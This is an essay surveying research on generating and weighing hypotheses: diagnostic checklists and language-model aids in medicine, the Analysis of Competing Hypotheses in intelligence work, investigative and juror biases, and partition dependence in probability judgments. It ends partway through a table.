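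Doctors treating real patients have to find the relevant facts themselves, and often attend to several people at once. In a small trial in Iowa, 14 doctors saw 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. After examining a patient, seven of the doctors read aloud a checklist of, on average, 22 possible causes of the main symptom. They considered 6.5 diagnoses per patient, while the doctors without checklists considered 3.4.

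The average error rate was 11.2% with checklists and 17.8% without, but there were only 17 errors and the difference was well within chance (p = .46). Reading the checklists can't explain much of the difference, because in 53 readings a doctor corrected a wrong diagnosis only once. That doctor had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, saw medication on the checklist and stopped two drugs, after which the swelling went down. The checklist doctors may have thought harder beforehand because they knew they would be reading one, or the difference may be luck.

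Reviews of checklists reach similarly cautious conclusions. An evidence summary by AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes checklists of medical content, such as possible diseases, from general reminders to think more carefully. Several studies found that a content checklist for reading electrocardiograms reduced errors, but the effects of other content checklists were often small or appeared only in some groups of clinicians. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four studies of checklists, of which two reported better diagnosis in cardiology and one reported no difference from usual care. In another study, *Diagnostic Errors*, checklists of possible diagnoses made no significant difference among trainee oral surgeons.

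Unlike a printed card, software can fit its list of possible diagnoses to the patient. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) combined 36 articles on programs that suggest diagnoses. The programs listed the right disease in 70% of cases, and Isabel, the best of those tested in several studies, did so in 89%. But older programs listed more than 40 diseases on average, and a doctor can overlook the right one in a list that long. The programs also found the right disease less often in complex cases, where doctors most need help.

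In studies that compared clinicians' diagnoses before and after they used a program, diagnoses improved by 0.15 of a standard deviation, a small but real gain. The suggestions came late, so this is further evidence that late advice can help. Six of nine studies found that the programs lengthened clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses. But two studies found that clinicians ignored the right disease when the program suggested it, and in a third, clinicians deleted the right disease from their own lists in about 6% of cases after consulting the program. Students and junior doctors generally gained the most. Only three of the 36 articles reported on programs that doctors used while treating patients.

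Hautz and colleagues ran a much larger trial in four Swiss emergency departments, which switched between periods with and without Isabel. The 1,204 patients had complaints with many possible causes, such as abdominal pain or unexplained fever. During the Isabel periods, nurses asked the doctors to consult the program right after examining the patient. Within two weeks, 18% of patients had died, needed unplanned care, gone unexpectedly to intensive care or received a different diagnosis, both in the periods with Isabel and in those without.

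Isabel didn't lengthen the doctors' lists of diagnoses. They recorded no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of patients with Isabel and 78% without, and two or more alternatives for 9% and 12%. This suggests that the program did little even to widen the set of diseases they considered. Timing may be part of the reason, since the doctors had already taken the patient's history when they used Isabel. Hautz and colleagues leave open whether using it earlier would work better. The residents also discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who may have supplied many of the diseases that Isabel could have suggested.

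The trial is strong evidence against a large benefit for patients in such departments. It's weaker evidence about diagnosis itself, because patients can need more care for reasons unrelated to a diagnostic mistake. When specialists reviewed the records of 50 patients who had one of the four outcomes, they found a missed opportunity to diagnose in 54%. The diagnosis changed within two weeks for 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial could not rule out a useful reduction in changed diagnoses.

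### Lists from language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a whole case description and explain their suggestions. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases published in a medical journal. They listed the right disease among their first ten in 36% of cases unaided, 44% with search engines and medical references, and 52% with a language model as well. Their lists were also more comprehensive with the model. The model's own list included the right disease in 59% of cases, so some clinicians must have left out a correct disease that the model could have suggested.

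The randomised trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) shows that a model can help physicians consider the right disease. But they still have to make the hardest choice, among the ten diseases on the list. The trial counted a physician as correct if the disease appeared anywhere on the list. This measure is reasonable for rare diseases, which doctors often fail to think of and can confirm with a specific test once they do. It's less informative when several diseases on a list would need different treatment at once.

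Studies that scored the final diagnosis have found widely varying gains. The largest was in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a study of 68 medical students. Students with a language model put the right disease first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of students with the model named the disease and none of the others did. A list can most help students who know little about a rare disease.

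*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists in blood diseases. The specialists had presumably already thought of the right diseases.

An early trial with practising doctors found almost no benefit from access to a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to a model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. The score covered the diagnoses, how well physicians argued for and against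 each disease, and what they would do next. Access to a good source of hypotheses therefore did not mean that doctors used it well.

Later trials changed how doctors and models worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen tested a system in which the clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians reached an accuracy of 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. Unlike in the British trial, advice that came second worked nearly as well as advice that came first, possibly because the model compared its suggestions with the clinician's own, while the British GPs received only a list of names.

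*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model over 736 case responses. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, and changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one. After seeing the model's correct answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 64% of the time.

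### Relying on wrong suggestions

A doctor who trusts suggestions more will accept more of the wrong ones as well as more of the right ones. In the 2026 study, when the model's advice came with a citation that supported it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, instead of 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, instead of 92%.

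Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Suppose that one of them is always right, and that it is the model in a share r of cases. Supportive citations gain 43 points in those cases and lose 57 points in the rest, so they improve accuracy only if 0.43r is greater than 0.57(1 − r), which means r must be above 0.57. A strong model advising a student will easily pass this threshold. The same model advising a specialist on her own subject may not, and neither the student nor the specialist can tell from the citation alone which situation they are in. The calculation also assumes that the citations caused the difference, but advice with a supporting citation may have been more persuasive in other ways.

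Wrong lists do damage even when nobody presents them as certain. In the study of rare blood diseases, less experienced physicians benefited much less from the lists when the models gave biased answers, and having the model reason further did not restore the benefit. Kämmer and colleagues cite similar evidence from before language models, in which computer readings of electrocardiograms made internists more accurate when the readings were correct and less accurate when they were wrong.

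The people who gain most from suggestions are therefore also the most vulnerable to bad ones. A student who has never seen granulomatosis with polyangiitis can't easily judge whether a program's suggestion of it is reasonable. One protection is to have doctors record their own hypotheses before they see the program's list, so that they have something to compare a wrong suggestion with. Yet the trials of early suggestions got their best results by showing the list first. None of these trials tested both orders with a list that was sometimes wrong, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would be lost by having doctors record their own hypotheses first.

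### Pooling hypotheses across people

Colleagues can suggest alternatives because people tend to miss different things, as the mechanics and students in Mehle's study of car faults did.

The Berlin results show how quickly pooling can work. In the hardest case, a dangerous heart rhythm, 45% of the students who wrote lists included the right diagnosis, but only 28% of all students made it their final answer. In the easiest case, pneumonia, 91% did. For a group of students picked at random, we can calculate how often the right diagnosis will be on at least one list, and how often more than half of the group will choose it.

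| Students | Hardest case: right diagnosis on at least one list | Hardest case: majority chooses it | Easiest case: majority chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 28% | 91% |
| 3 | 83% | 19% | 98% |
| 5 | 95% | 14% | 99% |

Voting improves accuracy in the easy case, where most students are right, and reduces it in the hard case, where most are wrong. Combining the students' lists brings the right diagnosis into the set even when most of them miss it. The figures for voting are a little too low, since the wrong answers may be scattered and the right one could then win with less than half the votes. Some of the students had seen a checklist that included the right disease, so lists made without help would contain it less often.

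Students who combine their lists of diagnoses still have the difficulty of choosing among them, and five students with four diagnoses each may produce a dozen different ones. The student who thought of the right disease may not have believed it was the answer, since many who listed it in the hardest case chose something else. But with the disease on the list, the group can order a test for it.

Many teams pool their ideas by talking, which can reduce the number of ideas they produce. In a series of brainstorming experiments in 1987, the social psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that groups whose members talked together produced fewer different ideas than the same number of people working alone. Social reasons, such as members leaving the work to others or fearing criticism, explained little of the loss. Most of it came from having to take turns. Output also fell when people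 were in separate rooms but only one could speak at a time. While someone else is talking, people can't voice their own ideas, and may forget them or decide that they aren't worth mentioning.

Brainstorming differs from diagnosis because it has no single right answer, and the experiments mainly counted ideas. But taking turns to speak should limit a medical team in the same way, and a meeting has another problem that brainstorming rules are meant to prevent. When a senior doctor opens with her own diagnosis, it becomes the focal hypothesis for everyone else. If each member writes a list before anyone speaks, the team keeps the ideas that talking would have lost and can still discuss and weigh them. The discussion is also valuable, since Hautz and colleagues note that pairs diagnose more accurately than individuals.

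Computer models, like people, can be swayed by seeing someone else's hypotheses first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model was meant to reason independently even after seeing the clinician's assessment. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a report in The Brighter Side of News, describes a check of 58 cases from the trial. The model's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went after the clinician, compared with 3% when it went first. A second opinion that repeats the first makes people more confident without giving them new hypotheses. However, the accuracy of the two arrangements differed by only three points, so the repetition may have done little harm in cases where the clinicians' lists were good.

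## Structured comparison of hypotheses in intelligence and criminal investigation

Doctors can use a checklist of diseases because medicine has a catalogue of them, but nobody has a catalogue of the reasons a foreign government might move its troops, or of the people who might have committed a particular murder. Intelligence analysts and detectives have to draw up their own lists. In a 1999 book, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer proposed a written procedure for this, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). American and British government handbooks recommend it as a protection against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes. Many people blame that tendency for the mistaken belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

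### Filling in the matrix

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) set out the method in eight steps in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. First, the analyst lists every possible hypothesis, worded so that only one can be true. Second, she lists the evidence, including her assumptions and anything she would expect to see under some hypothesis but doesn't. Third, she draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and marks each cell consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. She can double the mark if the item is particularly compelling. Fourth, she deletes rows that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart and reconsiders her list of hypotheses, going back to the start if she adds one.

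In the fifth step she counts the inconsistent marks in each column and tentatively prefers the hypothesis with the fewest. She ignores the consistent marks because Heuer held that evidence can disprove a hypothesis but cannot confirm it (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). She then checks whether her conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong, reports on all the hypotheses, and lists future events that would make her conclusion more or less likely.

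Suppose a confidential report has leaked. An employee or a hacker may have leaked it on purpose, or someone may have sent it out by mistake. In the table, C means consistent and I means inconsistent. The number beside each mark is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

| Evidence | Employee | Hacker | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked copy is the final draft | C (0.9) | C (0.5) | C (0.5) |
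| Someone removed the names of staff | C (0.9) | C (0.5) | I (0.1) |
| The file went out in office hours | C (0.9) | C (0.5) | C (0.9) |
| The file went to a foreign address | I (0.2) | C (0.8) | I (0.2) |
| Inconsistent marks | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 57% | 39% | 4% |

An analyst using ACH will suspect a hacker, because no evidence counts against that hypothesis. But if all three hypotheses were equally probable at first and the items of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule favours the employee. Each of the first three items is 1.8 times as probable if an employee leaked the report as it is if a hacker did, so together they favour the employee by almost six to one. The foreign address favours the hacker by only four to one. ACH misses the employee's advantage because it gives an item with a probability of 0.5 the same mark as one with a probability of 0.9. The analyst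 will even delete the first and third rows, because every hypothesis gets a C in those rows.

The method also has no step for considering how common each kind of event is. If employees cause 80% of such leaks, and hackers and mistakes cause 10% each, the probability that an employee did it rises to 91%, but the matrix stays the same.

Counting marks works well when some item of evidence is almost impossible under every hypothesis but one. For less conclusive evidence, the analyst could instead score each cell by the negative logarithm of the probability of that evidence under that hypothesis. If all the hypotheses were equally probable at first, the one with the lowest total would then be the most probable. ACH's marks are a crude version of these scores that treats all reasonably probable evidence as if it were certain.

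### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami and colleagues tested the method with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it. The others worked as they liked. All had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew 12 facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact applied to. They also knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. By Bayes' rule, he was most likely a Conda (46%), then Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) or Acanda (8%).

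| Share of analysts who | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| listed all four tribes | 92% | 100% |
| used all 12 facts | 92% | 68% |
| considered how well each fact separates the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 60% | 4% |
| chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

ACH made the analysts more thorough in several ways, but not more accurate. Both groups did little better than someone guessing among four tribes. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of as much as 25 points.

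Only five of the 25 analysts using ACH counted inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, and 19 added up consistent and inconsistent evidence. But following the rule strictly would not have helped. Suppose an analyst marks a fact about the man as inconsistent with a tribe if it is true of fewer than half its members. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie for first place with five marks each, and the Dengo, the second most probable tribe, come last with seven. Giving double marks for facts true of 10% or fewer doesn't break the tie. In the experiment, 80% of the analysts using ACH ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 19% of the others whose rankings the researchers could check.

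Ignoring the sizes of the tribes is just as damaging. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored them would choose the Acanda (36%) over the Conda (33%), although only one person in 20 is an Acanda.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities from the same experiment. ACH did not improve the analysts' accuracy, and those who used it gave the four tribes probabilities whose total exceeded 100% by more than the other group's did. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%.

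The scenario named all four tribes, so the analysts only had to copy them into the matrix. The experiment therefore tests how people weigh hypotheses, and provides little evidence about ACH's first step, thinking of them.

### Tests with less tidy evidence

Evidence from real informants doesn't come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used verbal evidence in an experiment with 227 Canadian graduates, who judged whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that rated one of these two possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants, each rated for reliability. Half the participants used ACH.

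In the researchers' worked example, a background check suggests that a suspect is a street artist, and an informant of unknown reliability agrees, but a completely reliable informant says he is a gang member. Weighting the evidence by its quality gives 2.5 points against "gang member" and 4 against "street artist", so "gang member" is preferred. Bayes' rule also favours "gang member", with a probability of 84%. But each informant of unknown reliability counts for half a point, so four more who call him an artist would raise the total against "gang member" to 4.5 and reverse the result. Bayes' rule would still give "gang member" 70%, because informants who are right only 55% of the time add little evidence.

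Participants using ACH were no closer to Bayes' rule than the others, even though the researchers applied the rule to each participant's own reading of the verbal evidence. Their answers to equivalent cases differed slightly more (by 22 points on average, against 18), a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They also gave weight to worthless evidence, treating an informant they considered no better than a coin toss as worth about a third as much as one they considered certain to be right. In both groups, the probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to between 113% and 121%, whereas support theory predicts 100% when there are only two.

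The researchers supplied both hypotheses, so this study also tested how people weigh hypotheses. Its participants were members of the public, but the tribe experiment, which used analysts, gives little reason to expect that professionals would use the technique better.

Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment, which they ran with Irwin, in which mock analysts' averaged judgments of three hypotheses were less accurate after they used ACH than before. People also tended to count two pieces of information as separate evidence even when one was certain to accompany the other, and pointing out the overlap made this worse.

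Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment came closer to a real case. She disguised the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons and tested the version of ACH that the British Cabinet Office taught to analysts. The method had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias or were influenced by the order of the information. Both are errors in weighing, so her results don't show whether ACH would have helped people think of the true explanation, that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

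Earlier trials were more favourable, but small. The experiment in Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, had 24 participants. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias in this experiment among participants without experience as analysts, but not among those with experience, who had shown less bias to begin with.

Kretz and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have counted the hypotheses people produced. The 27 junior engineers in their study did not consistently think of more with ACH than with two other techniques, neither of which is mainly for testing hypotheses. Some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH. There is therefore almost no evidence for or against the first step of ACH, generating hypotheses. A good test would give analysts a case file that doesn't name the true explanation, and count how many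 list it as a hypothesis.

### Naming a suspect early

Detectives face the same problem as analysts, but it is harder for them because a case usually has an obvious suspect. The blog post *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes an experiment by Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth in which people read a police file on a murder. Halfway through, the researchers asked them who did it, and nearly everyone named the obvious suspect. A stronger suspect emerged in the second half, but people still tended to blame the first one.

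O'Brien also found that students who named a suspect early remembered the evidence differently, read ambiguous evidence as pointing to guilt, and chose lines of inquiry that focused on their suspect. Students who then had to consider how their suspect could be innocent and argue against their own theory showed no more bias than students who had not named anyone. Those who instead had to name two more suspects were as biased as those who had named only one.

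Both remedies widen the set of hypotheses, but only the first makes people look again at the evidence against their favourite. People can name two more suspects in a few seconds without imagining how either could have committed the crime. The result agrees with the experiments on considering the opposite, and it counts against any procedure that asks only for a longer list. It doesn't show that alternative suspects are useless, because O'Brien did not ask the students to build a case against them.

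Institutions can strengthen the bias. In two further experiments, O'Brien (2009), in *A Recipe for Bias*, had people review a homicide file. Those who expected to be judged on how persuasively they could argue for a suspect's guilt found the evidence against him stronger than those who expected to be judged on something else. She argues that prosecutors work under this kind of pressure, though her participants were not prosecutors.

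Some researchers have studied how police officers come up with hypotheses, a step that tests of ACH leave out. In a study in Fahsing's *The Making of an Expert Detective*, English and Norwegian officers read invented cases and wrote down possible explanations and their next steps. Officers from the two countries, which train investigators differently, performed differently. Fahsing and Ask found that police recruits strongly favoured criminal explanations for an ambiguous event such as a disappearance. Skill at logical reasoning did not predict how well the recruits did, which suggests that people who evaluate arguments well may still be poor at coming up with explanations.

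Collaboration does not guarantee a wider search either. In *Hypothesis generation in investigative contexts*, Sandham found that it could lead people to stop looking once they had an adequate explanation, or to try to refute that explanation and so discover others.

### When jurors can imagine another culprit

Jurors hear the main hypothesis, that the defendant did it, from the start. Several experiments on how an alternative hypothesis affects verdicts use a case that the psychologist Gary Wells devised. A bus kills a woman's dog on a road that only two bus companies use. She is colour-blind and can't say whether the bus was blue or gray, but she sues the Blue Bus Company.

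Niedermeier (1999), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making*, compared two versions of the evidence about whether a blue or a gray bus hit a dog. In the first, the tyre tracks match eight of the ten blue buses and two of the ten gray ones. In the second, the tracks partly match one blue bus and one gray bus, and a test gives an 80% chance that the blue one was responsible. The probability that a blue bus did it is 80% in both versions, but in the first, jurors can easily picture one of the two matching gray buses hitting the dog.

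In one of his experiments, with 60 students, 14% ruled against the Blue Bus Company in the first version and 52% in the second, though their estimates of the probability that a blue bus did it hardly differed between versions. Across all four experiments, people who found it easier to imagine a gray bus being responsible were less willing to rule against the blue company (a correlation of 0.35).

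The jurors in both versions knew that the gray company was a possibility, so the difference came from how they used that alternative, not from whether they thought of it. Niedermeier considers this flawed reasoning because it appeared even among students who expected to defend their verdicts to a group. But a juror might reasonably object to holding a company liable because more of its buses have a common kind of tyre. That objection applies more to the first version than the second, and it doesn't depend on whether the juror thought of the alternative.

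Niedermeier also tested whether more alternatives have a larger effect. The defendant this time was a taxi company that owned 95 of the 100 cabs whose tyres matched the tracks. When the other five cabs belonged to one company, 29% of jurors ruled against the defendant. When they belonged to five different companies, 36% did, and when jurors knew only that the five cabs came from five other companies, 24% did. These differences could be due to chance, so a single alternative worked about as well as five. But the experiment can't show how much the first alternative mattered, because every version had one that was easy to picture.

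Earlier studies with murder mysteries had found that introducing more suspects did not reliably reduce people's belief that the first one was guilty. Those studies asked people for probabilities but not verdicts. A defence lawyer who names another suspect may thus change a juror's vote without much changing how likely the juror thinks it is that the defendant is guilty. Judging a method only by its effect on stated probabilities could miss this.

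### The case for a visible record

Supporters of structured methods also defend them for reasons other than accuracy. A completed matrix shows colleagues which hypotheses an analyst considered and why she rejected them, so a supervisor can question a single cell instead of the whole conclusion. Heuer argued that ACH also helps groups understand where they disagree and makes their disputes less personal.

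The tribe experiment gives this defence some support. Analysts using ACH recorded more of the evidence, and many more of them tested their assumptions. But their final conclusions matched their matrices in only 64% of cases, so a supervisor reading the matrices would often have been checking reasoning that the analyst had not followed. By contrast, all 16 of the untrained analysts whose work could be checked reached the conclusion that their notes implied. Only one analyst in the ACH group scored the evidence consistently from row to row.

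The method also changes in practice. A British defence handbook from 2013 tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores. Taking supporting evidence into account may be an improvement, but this is a different method under the same name, so two matrices labelled ACH may not be comparable.

Detectives in British police forces keep a simpler record, the decision log, of what they decided and why. Dando and Ormerod (2017) analysed a sample of logs and found that officers documented their decisions in very different ways, regardless of the type of case. Experienced officers recorded more hypotheses early in an investigation than less experienced ones, and moved between hypotheses both early and late. If a hypothesis is missing from a log, the officer may never have thought of it or may have thought of it without writing it down.

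A 2008 study by Jones, Grieve and Milne provides better evidence that structure helps reviewers. Investigators reviewed a closed murder case, and those with a tool listing what to examine, such as crime-scene management and house-to-house enquiries, produced better reviews. The tool may have worked simply by slowing people down, and it was a review guide, not a matrix of hypotheses. Rassin reported in 2018 that a pen-and-paper tool closer to ACH showed promise in reducing tunnel vision. It prompts investigators to consider how well the same evidence supports different hypotheses.

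A reviewer who spots a neglected hypothesis still has to persuade the team to pursue it. After a notorious wrongful conviction, the Dutch police appointed devil's advocates to challenge the theories of teams investigating major crimes. Investigators told the researchers Groenendaal and Helsloot that the advice was usually sound but did not fundamentally change the course of their investigations.

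## How a longer list can distort judgment

Adding a hypothesis to a list can change how probable the other hypotheses seem, and investigating every addition takes money and produces false alarms. People may overlook these effects and assume that an extra hypothesis will, at worst, waste a little time.

### Starting from equal shares

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, often ask an expert to divide 100% probability among a set of events that covers every possibility. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest that experts typically start by giving every event an equal share, then adjust the shares to fit what they know, but not far enough. Their answers therefore depend on how the analyst divided up the possibilities, an effect that psychologists call partition dependence.

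Suppose a manager is 70% sure that late deliveries are the carrier's fault and 30% sure that they are the warehouse's fault, but the probabilities she reports on a form fall halfway between her beliefs and an equal split among the listed causes. If the form lists only the carrier and the warehouse, an equal split gives each 50%, so she reports 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% for the carrier. If the form divides the warehouse into three causes that she thinks equally likely, an equal split gives each of the four causes 25%, so she reports 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 25% = 47.5% for the carrier.

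| Categories on the form | Carrier, in total | Warehouse, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier, warehouse | 60% | 40% |
| Carrier, three warehouse causes | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Three carrier causes, warehouse | 72.5% | 27.5% |

The manager's beliefs are the same in every row, but she mainly blames the warehouse in the second row and the carrier in the others. Support theory also predicts that splitting a category raises the total probability people assign to it, but here the manager can assign too much to the three warehouse causes even if she knows all of them well.

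Equal shares don't fully explain the fault-tree results, however. Students who saw a shortened tree with four branches gave "all other problems" 14%. If they had only started from an equal share of 25% and adjusted towards the 46.8% implied by the full tree, they would have answered somewhere between the two. Their answer was lower than both, so they must also have forgotten or discounted what the catch-all contained. Fox and Clemen find that the earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, including availability and ambiguous categories, don't fully account for partition dependence either. When people fill in a list, they probably both start from equal shares and forget or discount what the catch-all contains.

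### Evidence from experts, wordings and markets

Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies, both for separate events and for quantities that the analyst divides into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) lists studies that found it among professional forecasters, lawyers, restaurant managers and options traders. The traders made consistent choices when they knew the probabilities, and the grouping of events affected their choices only when they had to judge the probabilities themselves.

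The effect can occur without a printed list, because a question's wording may suggest how to divide the possibilities. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), while asking how likely the week's hottest day is to be Sunday suggests seven. Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that people gave higher answers to the first wording. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans, who each did all the tasks.

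The table shows the average answers to five questions. The last column shows how strongly equal shares must have influenced people, assuming everyone divided the possibilities as the wording suggested and the influence was the same for both wordings.

| Question about | Equal share under each wording | Average answer under each wording | Implied pull towards equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 15% |
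| Weather, five days of seven | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 47% |
| Sport | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 8% |
| Shares of 30 companies | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 4% |
| A job applicant with a good reference | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 31% |

The manager's halfway pull is therefore at the strong end of the range people showed. The difference for the 30 companies could easily be due to chance, and the difference for sport was statistically significant on only one of two tests. These figures may understate the pull, though, because the wording often failed to change how people thought. About a third of those who saw the two-way wording of the first weather question still answered within five percentage points of one in seven.

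The fourth study asked people to choose between a smaller certain payment and a larger uncertain one. In 2003, 23% took the gamble when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect did not recur. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful because three of the four studies showed the effect. They decided how to count the first study, in which two of three questions showed the effect, only after seeing the data. FORRT's database of replications lists the result as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. There is good evidence that the wording of a question shifts stated probabilities, usually by less than the original study suggested, but poor evidence that it shifts decisions.

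In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so a contract's price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. Anyone who spots a price that is too high can profit by selling. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) reports clear evidence of partition dependence in controlled experiments, including a two-hour laboratory market. Dividing a range of outcomes into separate contracts raised the range's total price, and trading did not remove the bias.

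### Correcting for the pull

An analyst who knows how people are influenced can try to work backwards. Suppose the manager fills in two forms and gives the carrier 60% with two categories and 47.5% with four. If her real belief is p and equal shares have a weight of w in both answers, then

(1 − w)p + w/2 = 0.60 and (1 − w)p + w/4 = 0.475.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w/4 = 0.125, so w is 0.5 and p is 0.70, her original belief. Clemen and Ulu (2008) use a model of this form in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, where an answer combines the support for an event with a term for equal shares. They derive a simple correction and report preliminary evidence that it works.

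The calculation works only if the pull is equally strong on both lists. If w were 0.5 with two categories but 0.6 with four, the manager would give the carrier 43% on the longer form, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the manager's real belief was 81%.

Suleymanov found that the pull does vary. In his model, people want to report what they believe but also prefer to stay noncommittal, and the result is

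reported probability of A = p(A)^λ / Σ p(E)^λ, where the sum runs over every event E on the list.

When λ is 1, people report their beliefs exactly, and when it is 0, they give every category an equal share. With λ at 0.5, the manager would give the carrier 60% on the short form and 47% on the long one, almost the same as before. He applied the model to an earlier experiment on coin flips. A single value of λ fitted the answers better overall than assuming no distortion, but fitted some groupings worse. Allowing λ to vary with the grouping worked much better. He could then estimate people's underlying beliefs from their answers to two-category questions. These estimates predicted their answers to other questions better than the true coin-flip probabilities did.

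Other remedies have done less well. Asking for a lower and an upper probability lets people express ignorance without choosing a single number, but untrained judges still showed the effect in the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. Careful questionnaire design doesn't remove the influence of starting values from expert surveys either, according to Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. They recommend correcting the answers with a model. The simplest precaution is to collect hypotheses freely, group them at a similar level of detail before anyone assigns numbers, and check whether grouping them differently changes the ranking.

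### Implausible options that raise confidence

Adding very implausible hypotheses to a list can make an existing one seem more probable, whereas partition dependence should make each existing hypothesis seem less probable as the list grows. Windschitl and Chambers report six experiments on such implausible hypotheses, which they call duds, in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (2004).

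In the first experiment, 44 students judged which answer had been the most popular in various surveys. For example, they rated how likely it was that American children had chosen pizza as their favourite dinner. Some students saw only pizza and hamburger as options, while others also saw eggplant Parmesan and grilled fish. The students rated pizza as more likely when the list included these two dishes, which hardly any child would choose. Across ten such questions, the average rating rose from 8.55 to 9.37 on an 11-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely".

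The students might have read "extremely likely" differently when the other options were worse. To test this, 111 students in the second experiment said either how much of an imaginary $5 they would bet on an answer or how probable it was as a percentage. With duds, the average bet rose from $3.36 to $3.77, but the average probability rose only from 67.3% to 68.6%, well within chance. The pattern was the same in the third experiment, which had 163 students and new trivia questions. Duds raised the average rating from 7.31 to 8.07 and the average bet from $2.92 to $3.28, but again did not reliably change the percentages.

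Windschitl and Chambers explain this as a contrast effect, in which pizza looks like a stronger candidate next to a "dud", an implausible alternative such as eggplant Parmesan. In the fourth experiment, 38 students rated how much children like pizza compared with all dinner foods, a question not about likelihood. Across questions of this kind, the average rating was 7.62 out of 9 when the survey had included duds and 7.20 when it had not.

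Another possible explanation is that people average the strength of the alternatives, so that adding a weak one lowers their overall impression of the competition. The fifth experiment tested this with raffles, in which the true probabilities are easy to calculate. In one raffle, the student held 39 tickets and a rival held 31, a 56% chance of winning. Adding players with two and three tickets lowers the chance to 52%, yet the 41 students rated their prospects higher, at 6.81 out of 9 instead of 6.23. Ratings rose, to varying degrees, in all eight sets of raffles. If people simply averaged, adding players with somewhat more tickets should also have raised optimism, because they too lower the average. Across the raffles it did not, so simple averaging is not the explanation, though a mixture of averaging and adding could be.

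In the sixth experiment, 193 students judged raffles either at their own pace or within three seconds. Some chose a percentage, and others marked a line with no numbers on it, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. All were told to be as accurate as they could.

| How students answered | Average without duds | Average with duds | Change |
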